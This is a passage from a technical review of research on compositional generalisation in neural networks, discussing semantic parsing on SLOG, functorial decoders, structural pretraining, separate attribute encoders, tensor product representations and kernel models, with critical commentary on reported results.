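The notation accounts for some of this gap. SLOG's standard format gives each thing and event a numbered variable, so "a cat slept" becomes cat(x₁) ∧ sleep.agent(x₂, x₁). T5's score rose from 40.6% with this format to 72.7% with a simpler one, in which the same sentence is sleep(agent=cat). Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two scores directly, because "a cat wanted to sleep" and "a cat wanted a different cat to sleep" are written the same way in the simpler format. Still, the large rise suggests that many of T5's errors came from producing the long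 notation rather than from misinterpreting the sentence.

### Adding left and right

The AM-Parser uses a network based on BERT, a pretrained encoder that gives each word a vector reflecting its context. The network assigns each word a small piece of meaning with a type, and fixed operations then fill the open slots or attach modifiers. These types don't distinguish left from right. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, kept the division between network and fixed operations but based the operations on CCG:

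1. BERT, whose weights stay fixed, turns the words into vectors.
2. The system drops words such as "the", and a small trained layer assigns each remaining word one of 26 types.
3. A parser applies 37 fixed rules to neighbouring pieces until they form a sentence.
4. The rules also determine the roles, as in the example with cats and dogs.

Only about 30,000 parameters need training, which takes eight minutes. When the parser received the correct types, its rules recovered the correct meaning for all but 13 of the 17,000 test sentences. Almost every error therefore came from giving a word the wrong type.

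The design includes a lot of prior knowledge. A program works out the correct types for the training sentences from their logical forms, and Wei added six types specifically to handle relative clauses, questions and ambiguous roles in SLOG. Wei states that the training set contains no relative clauses or questions, but Li and colleagues describe both as part of the training set and give examples. The test structures are new combinations of these, which makes the task hard but not as hard as Wei's description implies.

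The table gives average accuracy in percent, using Wei's grouping of the categories.

| Categories | AM-Parser, BERT | CCG, BERT | CCG, DeBERTa-v3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth (6) | 99.9 | 68.0 | 90.5 |
| New positions of modifiers and relative-clause gaps (5) | 55.6 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| Questions (6) | 54.4 | 75.6 | 93.3 |
| All 17 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

With BERT, the CCG system did better in all five categories with new positions and worse or no better in all six with new depths. Wei argues that direction is the simplest explanation, because it matters for position but not for depth. Wei could not test this by removing direction alone, since the rules rely on it to tell agents from themes. The two systems also differ in training and in the number of types.

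The scores for single categories suggest that direction mattered less. The AM-Parser scored zero in two categories, and Li and colleagues had already traced both failures to other causes. In "What did Max say that the dog found?", the link between "what" and "found" crosses another link. This version of the AM-Parser can't build crossing links, but a version that can scored 36%. For relative clauses such as "that Max gave a bone to", the parser needed pieces of word meaning that were rare in training. These two categories add 8.5 points to the CCG system's average lead, which is 5.1 points in total. On the other 15 categories, the AM-Parser averages 80.3%, compared with 76.3% for the CCG system.

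The best evidence for direction comes from prepositional phrases that modify subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". Accuracy on these rose from 57.6% to 92.8%. Wei explains that "on" has the same CCG type whether its phrase modifies a subject or an object, so the network has nothing new to learn. The same reasoning applies to relative clauses that modify subjects, but accuracy on those rose only from 55.8% to 61.9%.

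The overall lead is also small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 6.4 points for the CCG system and 4.3 for the AM-Parser. On nested clauses such as "Ava said that Emma believed that Max slept", individual runs of the CCG system scored from 0% to 99.6%. Its rules can handle the nesting, but the network often failed to supply the right types.

### What the larger encoder added

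Replacing BERT with DeBERTa-v3-large raised accuracy from 75.9% to 90.7% with the same types and rules, so the 14.8-point gain came from the encoder. More than half of the gain was on nesting, where the AM-Parser was already almost perfect with BERT. Wei didn't run the AM-Parser with DeBERTa, so the 20-point difference between the two systems mixes the effects of the grammar and the encoder.

Size alone doesn't explain the gain. The large versions of two other encoders, ELECTRA and ModernBERT, scored about 70%, well below their own smaller versions. DeBERTa-v3-base scored 75.1%, about the same as BERT. All these encoders were pretrained on ordinary text, which probably includes many of the structures that SLOG holds out. A correct answer may therefore depend partly on examples outside SLOG's training set.

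### The same types with learned rules

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) describes a similar system that uses 24 of these types but trains a small network to learn how neighbouring pieces combine, instead of using fixed rules. It scored 67.3% overall. It got every sentence right when a prepositional phrase modified an indirect object, but none when the phrase modified a subject. The later system, which uses fixed rules, got 92.8% of the subject cases right.

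In complete training sentences, modified nouns appear only to the right of the verb. A fixed rule for subjects accepts any NP, however the parser built it, but the learned rules apparently depended on where modified nouns had appeared. So directed types were not enough by themselves, and it was the fixed rules that let the parser reuse a modified noun in a new position. However, the learned rules handled all six nesting categories perfectly, including those where the later system struggled.

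A network can fit the COGS training sentences while allowing modifiers only after the verb, even though English also allows them before it. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argue in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that the large differences between scores on COGS tasks reflect deep properties of the tasks. A low score may then mean that the training examples fit more than one rule, and a built-in rule helps by fixing the choice in advance.

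### Guaranteeing that composition carries over

Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, makes a stronger claim, which is that compositional generalisation is the same thing as preserving composition. A decoder D turns a sequence of instructions into an output. It preserves composition if

D(w₁w₂) = D(w₁) ⊕ D(w₂),

so that decoding a long sequence gives the same result as decoding its two halves separately and joining the outputs. Mathematicians call a map that preserves composition a functor. Sargsyan adds a second condition, called descent, for tasks in which different sequences mean the same thing. The decoder has to give these sequences equivalent outputs.

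The task in the experiments is to draw loops on surfaces. On a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), *a* means a loop around the ring and *b* means a loop through the hole. The loop for *ab* can slide smoothly into the loop for *ba*, so the two count as equivalent.

The first theorem concerns a "transport decoder", which has a separate small network for each letter and joins the loops these networks produce. The decoder preserves composition for any weights and any sequence length, because it only joins separate outputs. The theorem assumes that each letter's loop starts and ends at the same point and winds around the surface correctly. For descent, it also assumes a suitable deformation between equivalent loops, which a further network has to learn if the task needs one.

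The second theorem concerns softmax attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions. Softmax gives every position some weight, so the output for w₁ can depend on the symbols in w₂. If another sequence with the same meaning replaces w₂, the two conditions imply that the output for w₁ stays the same, but attention to the new symbols changes it. Sargsyan concludes that no setting of the weights can satisfy both conditions.

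This conclusion is too strong as stated. If the weights that carry information between positions are zero, attention has no effect and the argument fails. A related theorem in the appendix avoids this problem by covering only generic weights, which excludes such special cases. According to the appendix, a transformer can still learn to preserve composition approximately.

The two theorems also use different standards. The transport decoder only has to produce loops that can be continuously deformed into each other, while the attention network has to produce identical outputs. The transport decoder would also fail the second standard, since it produces different loops for *ab* and *ba* when it joins the letters in order. In the torus experiment, it made these outputs identical by counting the letters and drawing every *a* before every *b*, but this breaks the first condition for *ba*.

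### What the loop experiments tested

The networks were trained on sequences of one or two letters and tested on sequences of up to ten. On the torus, the transport decoder had about half the error of the best design that didn't join separate loops. On two circles that touch at a point, where order matters, its error was 0.054, compared with 0.537 for a transformer and 0.297 for a recurrent network.

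The comparison on the circles seems unfair to the transformer. The training loss compares two sets of points and ignores the order in which the network drew them. Going around the first circle and then the second covers the same points as the opposite order, so the transformer couldn't learn the order from the loss, while the transport decoder had it built in. Even on two-letter sequences, a length it had trained on, the transformer put only 33% of the segments on the correct circle.

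The Klein bottle, a closed surface with a twist, is a better test of built-in structure. Going around *b* reverses the direction of *a*. On ten-letter sequences that mixed the letters, the transport decoder had an error of 1.52, and adding a learned deformation for this rule reduced it to 0.82. When every *a* came before every *b*, so that the rule didn't matter, the deformation made almost no difference, with an error of 0.84 without it and 0.82 with it.

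None of the theorems proves that preserving composition and generalising are equivalent. A decoder that draws *a* badly will still preserve composition, but it will repeat the mistake in every sequence. A correct answer also doesn't always require the network's vectors to preserve composition exactly. BERT uses softmax attention, so every word can affect every other word's vector. But Wei's system keeps only the highest-scoring type for each word, and small changes to a vector usually don't change that choice. The fixed rules then combine the types exactly.

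Interpreting language also requires some of the influence between words that the transport decoder excludes. For example, "saw" can be a noun or a verb, and only the surrounding words show which. Sargsyan tested no language tasks and says that applying the method to language would first require a suitable formal account of language's structure.

### Teaching the bias through pretraining

A designer can also leave the transformer unchanged and teach it the desired operations through pretraining. *Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond* (Lindemann, 2025) develops both specialised architectures and pretraining on artificial tasks. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2024) introduces STEP, the version of this pretraining for syntax trees.

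The researchers trained T5 on 4.2 million further examples, made from 2.1 million automatically parsed sentences. Each example contains a sentence and instructions that assign an operation to each grammatical relation. For "Mary saw a cat", the instructions might put the subject in labelled brackets after the verb and move the object to the front, which gives "a cat saw ( nsubj Mary )". The network doesn't receive the parse tree, so it has to infer the grammar from the sentence. When it later trains on a real task, adjustable vectors replace the instructions.

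The network seems to reuse what it learned. Lindemann and colleagues found attention heads that looked up the instruction for a particular relation, such as the object. After they trained the network on new artificial transformations, blocking the relevant heads' access to the adjustable vectors reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, compared with less than one point for randomly chosen look-up heads.

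The pretraining helped most when there were few examples. With 100 examples of turning active sentences into passive ones, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 57.9%. A version of T5 trained to output the trees reached 45.0%, so training on transforming trees helped more than training on producing them.

On SLOG, the effects differed by category. These results use the simpler output format, so they aren't comparable with Wei's.

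| Accuracy on SLOG (%) | T5 | T5 trained to output trees | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifiers in new positions | 79.5 | 82.8 | 87.5 |
| New gap positions | 81.4 | 86.8 | 47.6 |
| New questions | 82.4 | 78.8 | 84.8 |
| Nesting depth | 71.1 | 72.2 | 79.8 |
| Overall | 77.6 | 78.3 | 79.3 |

The overall gain of 1.7 points is small compared with the variation between runs, but results on modifiers and nesting clearly improved. Accuracy on new gaps fell by 34 points. It fell by a similar amount in a simplified version of STEP but not in the version that produced trees, so practice with the transformations seems to be the cause. This may be because the operations combine each word with its dependents, and none of them connects a phrase with a distant gap. A learned bias can therefore mislead a network much as a built-in one can. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*,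 Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) also trained language models on sentence transformations and found that the models' ability to combine what they had learned remained limited.

ATIS, a collection of questions about flights, allows a direct comparison between pretraining and one of the thesis's specialised architectures. That architecture first predicts which output symbols each word contributes, then puts them in order.

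| Accuracy on ATIS (%) | T5 | STEP | Specialised architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test questions | 85.5 | 84.2 | 76.6 |
| Questions with more conditions than in training | 32.0 | 38.4 | 41.4 |

The specialised architecture had the highest average on longer questions, but its results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 13.5 points) and it was clearly worse on ordinary questions. STEP gained about two thirds as much on longer questions and lost little on ordinary ones.

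Lindemann and colleagues point out that specialised architectures are often hard to train without the correct grammatical analyses, and that a new kind of task may require a new design. STEP needs its extra pretraining only once, but it still depends on an automatic parser and on 14 operations that the researchers chose by hand. Because pretraining takes a lot of computation, they didn't test which of these operations helped.

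## Separate encoders and role–filler codes for image attributes

The designer of a parser can take a list of types from a grammar. For images, the designer has to decide in advance which attributes every image has, such as shape, size and colour, and give each one its own place in the network. Researchers usually test this idea on datasets of simple images with every attribute labelled, so that they can hold out any combination of attributes.

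### How new is a new combination?

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models to compare such designs. They noticed that earlier studies had given the same name to tests of very different difficulty, so they introduced an index, c, to control their difficulty. Each test image shares some number of attributes with the training image most similar to it, and c is the smallest of these numbers across all test images.

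Suppose pictures vary in shape, size and colour, with two values each. The researchers mark some values of each attribute, here circle, large and blue. Pictures with at most c marked values go into the training set, and the rest go into the test set.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | always training | test if c = 0 |
| Small circle | test if c = 0 | test if c = 0 or 1 |
| Large square | test if c = 0 | test if c = 0 or 1 |
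| Large circle | test if c = 0 or 1 | test if c = 0, 1 or 2 |

At c = 1, the large blue circle shares at most one attribute with any training picture. The small blue circle shares two attributes with the small blue square, but blue and circle never occur together in training. Every test picture at c = 1 contains an unseen pair like this. At c = 2, training includes every pair, and only the combination of all three marked values is new.

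The difference matters because a network might learn "large circle" as a single feature. At c = 2 it could still name the large blue circle correctly, because it has seen a large red one. At c = 1 there are no large circles in training, so the network has to recognise size and shape separately.

The researchers marked fewer values for low c and more for high c, so that the training set always contained about 60% of the images. The effect of c therefore doesn't come from the amount of data. But c describes only the most unusual test images. For example, each Shapes3D image shows a solid object in a coloured room and has five attributes. At c = 1, the marked values imply that about two thirds of the test images share four attributes with some training image, and fewer than 1% share only one.

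### Three ways to divide the network

The main comparison used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, in three designs:

- **One shared network.** It turns the picture into a single vector, and a small output layer for each attribute reads its answer from that vector.
- **Fully separate networks.** Each attribute has a complete ResNet-18 of its own.
- **Attribute Invariant Network (AIN).** Each attribute has its own first layer and its own output layer, but the layers in between have the same weights for all attributes.

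The shared layers of an AIN process each attribute's version of the picture on its own, so the vectors for shape and colour never merge. With h for the first layer, m for the shared layers and g for the output layer, the answer for attribute i is

gᵢ(m(hᵢ(picture))).

For the datasets, which had three to six attributes, an AIN needs 6.4% to 16% more parameters than one shared network. Camposampiero and colleagues put the overhead of fully separate networks at 300% to 600%, which seems to include the first network. The AIN saves parameters but probably not much computation, because the shared layers must run once for every attribute.

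The name refers to the goal that the answer for one attribute should not change when another attribute does. For instance, recolouring a circle should not change the answer "circle". The researchers prove the weaker result that an error on colour never adjusts the first layer for shape. That layer still receives the whole picture, including colour, and using colour can reduce its training error. In the grid at c = 1, every blue training picture is a small square. A shape network could therefore answer "square" whenever it detected blue without making a training error, but it would get every blue circle wrong. A fully separate network could make the same mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that neither design guarantees complete separation.

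### Accuracy on unseen pairs

The table gives the percentage of test images at c = 1 for which a network identified every attribute correctly, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the best result from any shared network in the study, including much larger ones.

| Dataset | Shared ResNet-18 | AIN | Fully separate | Best shared network of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (rendered solids, 4 attributes) | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 39.4 |
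| I-RAVEN (shapes from reasoning puzzles, 3) | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 | 44.9 |
| MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robot arm, 6) | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 | 57.9 |
| Cars3D (images of car models, 3) | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 | 40.4 |

Separate networks also raised accuracy on new combinations from 85.5% to 96.1% on Shapes3D and from 21.4% to 61.3% on dSprites, a set of flat white shapes. They beat every shared network on all six datasets. On familiar combinations, the shared ResNet-18 and the separate networks performed similarly, both scoring above 99% on every dataset except Cars3D, where they scored 93% and 95%.

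AINs scored 23.4 percentage points higher than the shared ResNet-18 on average. On CLEVR, they slightly outscored the fully separate networks, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Part of the average gain comes from a weak baseline. On I-RAVEN, the AIN led ResNet-18 by 55 points but the best shared network by only 21, and on MPI3D the shared DenseNet-161 did better than the AIN. The same DenseNet got only 6.8% on I-RAVEN, so no shared network was good throughout, but the choice of ordinary layers can evidently matter as much as separating the first one. In a related test, replacing ResNet-50's fixed activation function (the curve applied to each weighted sum) with an adjustable one raised its accuracy on I-RAVEN by 32 points, although the same change made another type of network slightly worse on average.

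The fully separate networks had another advantage. Their output layer compares the result with a fixed vector for each possible value, and neighbouring values, such as adjacent sizes, have similar vectors. The researchers found that this helped considerably on dSprites but made little difference on most other datasets. So separation may not account for the whole 40-point gain on dSprites.

They interpret success at c = 1 as a sign that a network has separated the attributes. They infer this from the network's answers, since they didn't score its vectors directly with measures like those for linear factorisation. Their results are strong evidence that the bias improves held-out accuracy, but only indirect evidence about the structure of the code.

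### Easier and harder tests

Accuracy usually rose with c, for shared and separate networks alike.

| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, shared ResNet-18 | 0 | 21.4 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| dSprites, fully separate | 0 | 61.3 | 99.6 | 97.2 |
| CLEVR, shared ResNet-18 | 0 | 24.7 | 45.5 | 71.7 |
| CLEVR, fully separate | 0 | 54.0 | 78.5 | 94.7 |

On dSprites, separate networks tripled accuracy at c = 1, but the benefit disappeared once training included every combination of three attributes (c = 3). On CLEVR, it remained large. Testing only one value of c can therefore give a misleading estimate of how much this built-in structure helps. Accuracy also didn't always rise with c. On MPI3D, the shared network scored 95% at c = 3 but only 66% at c = 4.

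At c = 0, where every test image has at least one attribute value that never appeared in training, almost every network scored zero on every dataset. This is only weak evidence that the networks couldn't recognise new values. As with the unseen word on SCAN, training never rewards an ordinary output layer for choosing a value that doesn't occur, so a network could recognise that a shape was larger than any before it and still be unable to choose the right label. Separate encoders can help a network recombine known values, but they didn't help it name new ones in these tests. Even the fully separate networks scored zero, although they had a slightly better chance because their fixed vectors for known and unknown sizes resembled each other.

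### Pretraining and longer training

Pretraining an undivided network on other images did not provide the same benefit in tests by Camposampiero and colleagues. They took three shared networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further on each dataset. At c = 1, the pretrained networks did worse than identical networks trained from scratch in all 18 cases. On I-RAVEN, ResNet-101 got 34% from scratch and 8% after pretraining. On Cars3D, pretraining also reduced accuracy on familiar combinations from 93% to 67%, so some of the harm there was unrelated to recombination. ImageNet photographs have one class label each and look very different from these test images, so the result may not hold for models with broader pretraining.

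More training didn't help either. The researchers trained ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as many steps to look for grokking, the delayed generalisation found on modular arithmetic. On Cars3D, this meant 60,000 passes through the data instead of 250. In the best cases accuracy levelled off below 100%, and in the worst cases it collapsed even on familiar combinations. They tested only one type of network, on three datasets, so the results don't rule out delayed generalisation in other networks.

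These runs used a simpler test that holds out combinations of only two attributes at a time. It needs a new model for every pair, but it shows which pairs are difficult. The combination of shape and size was hard for almost every network on every dataset that had both. On dSprites, most shared networks named none of the held-out shape–size combinations correctly, and the best got 18%. Separate networks averaged 84% over five runs, with a spread consistent with four nearly perfect runs and one at about 20%. A possible reason for the difficulty is that changing an object's size, unlike changing its colour, alters the outline that the network needs to identify the shape.

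Some of the networks had also handled new combinations better earlier in training. The researchers followed the usual practice of keeping the version of each network with the best accuracy on familiar combinations. In the two-attribute tests, the version that did best on new combinations scored about nine points higher on them, on average, than the version they kept. But picking that version requires the test results, and selecting by accuracy on one other held-out combination worked slightly worse than the usual practice.

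### Soft tensor products

Separate encoders give each attribute its own weights, while a disentangled code gives each attribute its own numbers within a single vector. Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, argue that disentangled codes suit gradient descent badly because an error about colour changes only the numbers for colour. They think the network would learn more smoothly if it could adjust all the numbers together. AINs follow nearly the opposite reasoning, since they prevent errors on one attribute from affecting the first layer for another.

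Their alternative is a TPR in which the roles are kinds of attribute, such as floor colour, and the fillers are values, such as magenta. If each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the TPR places the fillers side by side, as a disentangled code does. With other role vectors, the same numbers encode more than one attribute.

One of their examples uses the role vectors shape = (1, 0) and colour = (1, 1), with the fillers red = (1, 2, 3), blue = (2, 2, 3) and square = (0, 0, 1). The TPR for a red square has two columns, red + square = (1, 2, 4) and red alone, (1, 2, 3). Unbinding is then simple arithmetic, since reading the second column gives the colour and subtracting it from the first gives the shape.

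Only a few isolated points in the six-dimensional space are exact TPRs of this kind, and an encoder has difficulty producing one exactly. A Soft TPR is any vector within a small distance of an exact one. Suppose the encoder produces the columns (1.1, 2, 4) and (1.2, 2, 3). Unbinding gives (1.2, 2, 3) for the colour, which is 0.2 away from red and 0.8 away from blue. For the shape, it gives (−0.1, 0, 1), which is 0.1 away from square. The nearest fillers are red and square, so the vector can still be read as a red square.

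The network learns such codes as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a vector.
2. The network unbinds one filler for each role, using random role vectors that stay fixed.
3. It replaces each result with the closest entry in a learned list of fillers.
4. It builds an exact TPR from these entries, and a decoder redraws the picture from it.

Training penalises differences between the original and the redrawn picture, and also the distance between the encoder's vector and the exact TPR. These penalties produce vectors of the right form, but they don't tie a particular role to an attribute such as floor colour. The researchers therefore train on pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, and give the network the identity of that attribute but not its values. The network has to make the fillers for the corresponding role differ more between the two pictures than the fillers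 for any other role. When those fillers are swapped between the two codes, the decoder must also be able to draw each picture from the other's altered code.

### What the relaxation improved

Sun and colleagues (not the group behind RotatE) scored the exact TPR codes from step 4 with DCI, a common measure of disentanglement. DCI is close to 1 when each part of the code depends on one attribute and each attribute affects one part.

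| DCI score | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft TPR | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.828 |
| Best disentangled code trained on similar pairs | 0.664 | 0.963 | 0.355 |
| Best disentangled code trained without pairs | 0.382 | 0.884 | 0.475 |

The improvement on MPI3D is very large, but on Shapes3D an existing method scored slightly higher. When the researchers greatly strengthened the penalty for departing from an exact TPR, the MPI3D score fell from 0.828 to 0.598, which supports their view that exactness makes the code harder to learn. Reducing the overlap between attributes lowered the MPI3D score to 0.704, but scores varied so much between runs that the benefit of overlap is less certain.

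The codes also worked better when there was little labelled data. A small network trained on 100 labelled examples from MPI3D predicted 49% of the variation in the attributes from Soft TPRs, compared with 21% from the best disentangled code. Soft TPRs also did better than the exact TPRs from the same model. With 100 examples from Cars3D, the network predicted 64% of the variation from the soft version and 36% from the exact one. The exact version may do worse because rounding to the nearest filler discards useful detail about values that fall between two entries in the list.

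The researchers also suggest that overlapping attributes make the code more expressive, because every attribute can use the whole space. This seems doubtful for exact TPRs. Unbinding recovers the fillers perfectly, so a TPR contains the same information as those fillers placed side by side. Any advantage must come from how easily a network can learn or read the code.

The main results are evidence that a built-in role–filler form can produce compositional structure in the vectors, and that the resulting code reduces the number of labelled examples needed. None of them involves held-out combinations, so they don't show whether the code also helps with new combinations, and other disentangled codes have often failed to generalise to them. Camposampiero's team measured accuracy on new combinations and Sun's team measured the code, so their results don't really contradict each other. Nobody has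 compared the two kinds of design in the same test.

### Attention over roles and fillers

Once a network has a role–filler code, its later layers still have to use it. An ordinary attention layer compares whole vectors and has no built-in access to roles. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz designed TPR-Attention to work on roles and fillers directly, in three steps. Suppose the layer's memory contains a blue square, a yellow triangle and a red circle, and the layer must retrieve the shape of the yellow object.

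1. **Matching.** The layer compares yellow with the colour of each object and multiplies the object by the similarity. If the colour vectors are at right angles, the similarities are 0, 1 and 0, and only the yellow triangle remains.
2. **Extraction.** It unbinds the shape role, which returns the vector for triangle.
3. **Rebinding.** It multiplies this vector by a learned matrix and binds the result to a role in the output object.

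The memory can't simply be the sum of the objects, which would bring back the binding problem. The layer therefore stores the tensor product of each object with itself:

memory = O₁ ⊗ O₁ + O₂ ⊗ O₂ + O₃ ⊗ O₃.

The memory holds two copies of each object, one for matching and one for extraction, so it is large. A TPR with 6,000 entries, like the earlier one with twenty roles, would need a memory with 36 million entries. Searching for two properties at once, such as a yellow object that is also large, requires a third copy.

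In the experiments, each example consisted of two objects and the name of an attribute. The correct output was the first object with that attribute changed to match the second. If the first is a small red square, the second is a large blue circle and the attribute is colour, the answer is a small blue square. The researchers held out red squares, squares on the right, or large objects on the right from training. In some tests one of the input objects was a held-out combination, and in others only the correct output was.

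TPR-Attention had a lower error on the held-out combinations than one layer of ordinary attention or a one-layer residual network. The comparison was fair in one important respect: all three networks started from a copy of the first object and only had to learn the change. But the task suits the new layer almost perfectly, because the layer can solve the basic version by subtracting the old colour and adding the new one under the same role. The layer also didn't need the full matching step, because the researchers gave each object an identifying tag. It could find the right object by that tag instead of by a property such as yellow.

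### When attributes interact

Subtracting one filler and adding another is enough to change an attribute only if the attributes are independent. The researchers therefore added a component to each object that depended on two attributes together. For size and position, it was the sum of the two codes, rescaled to length 1, and for shape and colour, it was a randomly weighted mixture. To turn a red square into a blue one, a network has to produce the blue-square component, which it can't copy from either the red square or the blue circle.

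TPR-Attention again had the lower error, and Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz believe that no earlier architecture has generalised this well when attributes interact. The shape–colour test gives limited support for that claim. Each shape and each colour has a one-hot code, so every pair picks out its own set of random weights. If these weights are independent, the component for a red square can't be inferred from the other pairs. When the correct output is a red square and neither input is one, no network could predict that component, so a lower error must come from predicting the rest of the object more accurately. Size and position interact by a regular rule, so the size–position test is a better test of whether a network can learn an interaction.

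The researchers also point out that they compared only single layers. The advantage could shrink or vanish if the ordinary layers were stacked, as they usually are in neural networks. The objects had only a handful of attributes, and the researchers wrote the codes for all of them by hand from the dataset's records, so the layer never processed an image.

### Who supplies the factors

Each of these designs requires someone to know the attributes in advance, but they need different amounts of help. TPR-Attention received the finished codes, while the separate encoders received pictures and a label for each attribute they had to predict. Many earlier modular networks failed because they had to discover what each module should do. Labels solve this problem by giving each encoder a fixed task, so an encoder trained only on shape labels gets no training signal for colour.

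The labels don't have to be perfect. In another test on MPI3D, Camposampiero and colleagues changed two labels at random in 10% of the training images and removed the labels for colour and horizontal position. At c = 1, fully separate networks still got 71% right, compared with 47% for AINs and 38% for the best of three shared networks. But the networks no longer had to predict the two unlabelled attributes, so the test doesn't show that an encoder can learn an attribute without labels. Each new attribute would still need its own set of labels.

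Soft TPR needs less supervision because it never receives the attribute values, but it still requires pairs of images that differ in one known attribute. A drawing program or a robot arm can easily produce these pairs by changing only an object's colour, whereas ordinary photographs rarely come in such pairs.

Better engineering alone can't remove the need for this help completely. As Sun and colleagues recount, earlier research proved that a network can't learn disentangled codes from unlabelled data without some further assumption. For example, we would probably describe each dot on a page by its horizontal and vertical position, but its positions along the two diagonals describe it just as well. If the dots form a round, bell-shaped cloud, the two diagonal positions vary independently of each other, just as the horizontal and vertical positions do. Nothing in the data then favours one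 description over the other, although only one matches the attributes the designer had in mind.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz hope to replace their hand-written codes with the output of a learned encoder, since other researchers have recovered disentangled attributes from images. The encoder would have to produce correct codes for combinations it had never processed. If it coded a red square as a red circle, TPR-Attention would apply the correct operations to a red circle.

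## Why a factored representation can still fail on new combinations

Even if an encoder produced the right code for every new combination, the layers after it would still have to turn that code into an answer, and they have trained only on codes for familiar combinations. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, studied this problem by leaving out the encoder. They gave a network two coordinates, x and y, in separate groups of input units, and trained it to draw a blurred spot, or bump, at that point in a 28×28-pixel image.

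### Several bumps instead of one

In the training pictures, the bump appeared everywhere except in a large square in the middle. The pictures therefore included every value of x and every value of y, but no (x, y) pair inside the square.

In one version of the experiment, 28 input units coded x and another 28 coded y. In another, each coordinate had a single unit that grew more active as the coordinate increased. Both codes are perfectly disentangled, but the networks failed with both. When the researchers asked for a bump inside the square, the networks drew several, in places where training bumps had shared one of the two coordinates. They failed in the same way when the missing region was in a corner.

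The output pictures gave the first clue that the network was superimposing pictures it had memorized. The output for an unseen pair was close to the sum of two other outputs, one for the right x with an average of the training values of y, and one for the right y with an average of the training values of x.

Liang and colleagues then looked at the layers in between. Linear probes for x and y became less accurate from layer to layer. The researchers also measured how each layer's activations changed when x or y moved by a small step, and computed

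score = 1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy),

where g_xx and g_yy are the squared lengths of the two changes, and g_xy multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the products. If a step in x changes two units by (1, 0) and a step in y changes them by (0, 1), the score is 1. If both steps change them by (1, 1), it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, the lowest possible value. This score also fell with depth.

The task doesn't require the score to fall. Moving a round bump to the right and moving it up change the picture in perpendicular ways, so a network that drew perfect bumps would still score about 1 at its output. But the decline was gradual, and a correlation between mixing and failure doesn't prove that one causes the other. The attempts to repair the network are better evidence about the cause.

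### Drawing each coordinate separately

A bump is the product of a vertical stripe at x and a horizontal stripe at y, because a pixel is bright only where both stripes are bright. Both fixes that worked made the network learn the stripes.

The first changed the architecture by giving each of the 28 values of x and the 28 values of y its own learned picture, the same size as the output. Later layers combined the two pictures for each input. Without further constraints, the network had the lowest error on familiar pairs and the highest on unseen ones. As with many modular networks, the design could represent a compositional solution, but training didn't produce one.

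The researchers then added two penalties. One favoured pictures made from only a few patterns of rows and columns, and the other discouraged those patterns from varying from pixel to pixel. The first helped slightly, while the second helped much more but increased the error on familiar pairs. Using both gave the best results in the unseen region, with a low error on familiar pairs. The learned pictures also turned into stripes.

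The second repair changed the training data rather than the architecture. The researchers added 56 pictures of single stripes, one for each value of each coordinate. For an unseen pair of coordinates, a network trained only on stripes drew a cross in the right place instead of a bump. After also training on some bumps, all outside the missing region, the network drew proper bumps inside that region.

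For a picture N pixels wide, this took about 2N stripes and 7N bumps, or 252 pictures when N is 28. With bumps alone, the number of examples needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as N³. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the data needed by about eight with bumps alone, but only doubles it when stripes are included.

The stripes may also have helped simply because they cross the missing region. Pixels near the centre of that region would have been dark in nearly every bump picture, so a network trained only on bumps had learned to keep them dark. The penalties are more convincing in this respect because they worked without any new pictures.

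### Models that can only add

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, explain mathematically why superposition is such a natural mistake. They studied kernel models, which compare a new input with every training example and add up the learned contributions, weighted by similarity. Training changes only the final readout, while the representation stays fixed. Very wide neural networks and networks that start with large weights behave approximately like this.

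The researchers assumed a well-structured representation, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. They proved that such a model's answer to a new input is a sum of values, one for each part and each combination of parts that occurred in training. If inputs have only two parts, a new pair has no value of its own, and the answer is

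f(new pair) = f₁(first part) + f₂(second part).

This is the additive form from the coloured-shapes example, applied to the answer instead of the code. It is enough if the answer is a sum of one term per factor. Exclusive-or is the simplest task where the answer isn't such a sum. In this example, the answer is +1 if an object is blue or a circle but not both, and −1 otherwise.

| | Square | Circle |
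|---|---|---|
| Red | −1 | +1 |
| Blue | +1 | −1 |

If every answer were a colour value plus a shape value, the two diagonals would have the same total, since each diagonal contains each colour and each shape once. In the table, one diagonal adds up to −2 and the other to +2, so no choice of values can reproduce the table, or even get all four signs right. If training leaves out the blue circle, the additive rule predicts 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3, but the right answer is −1.

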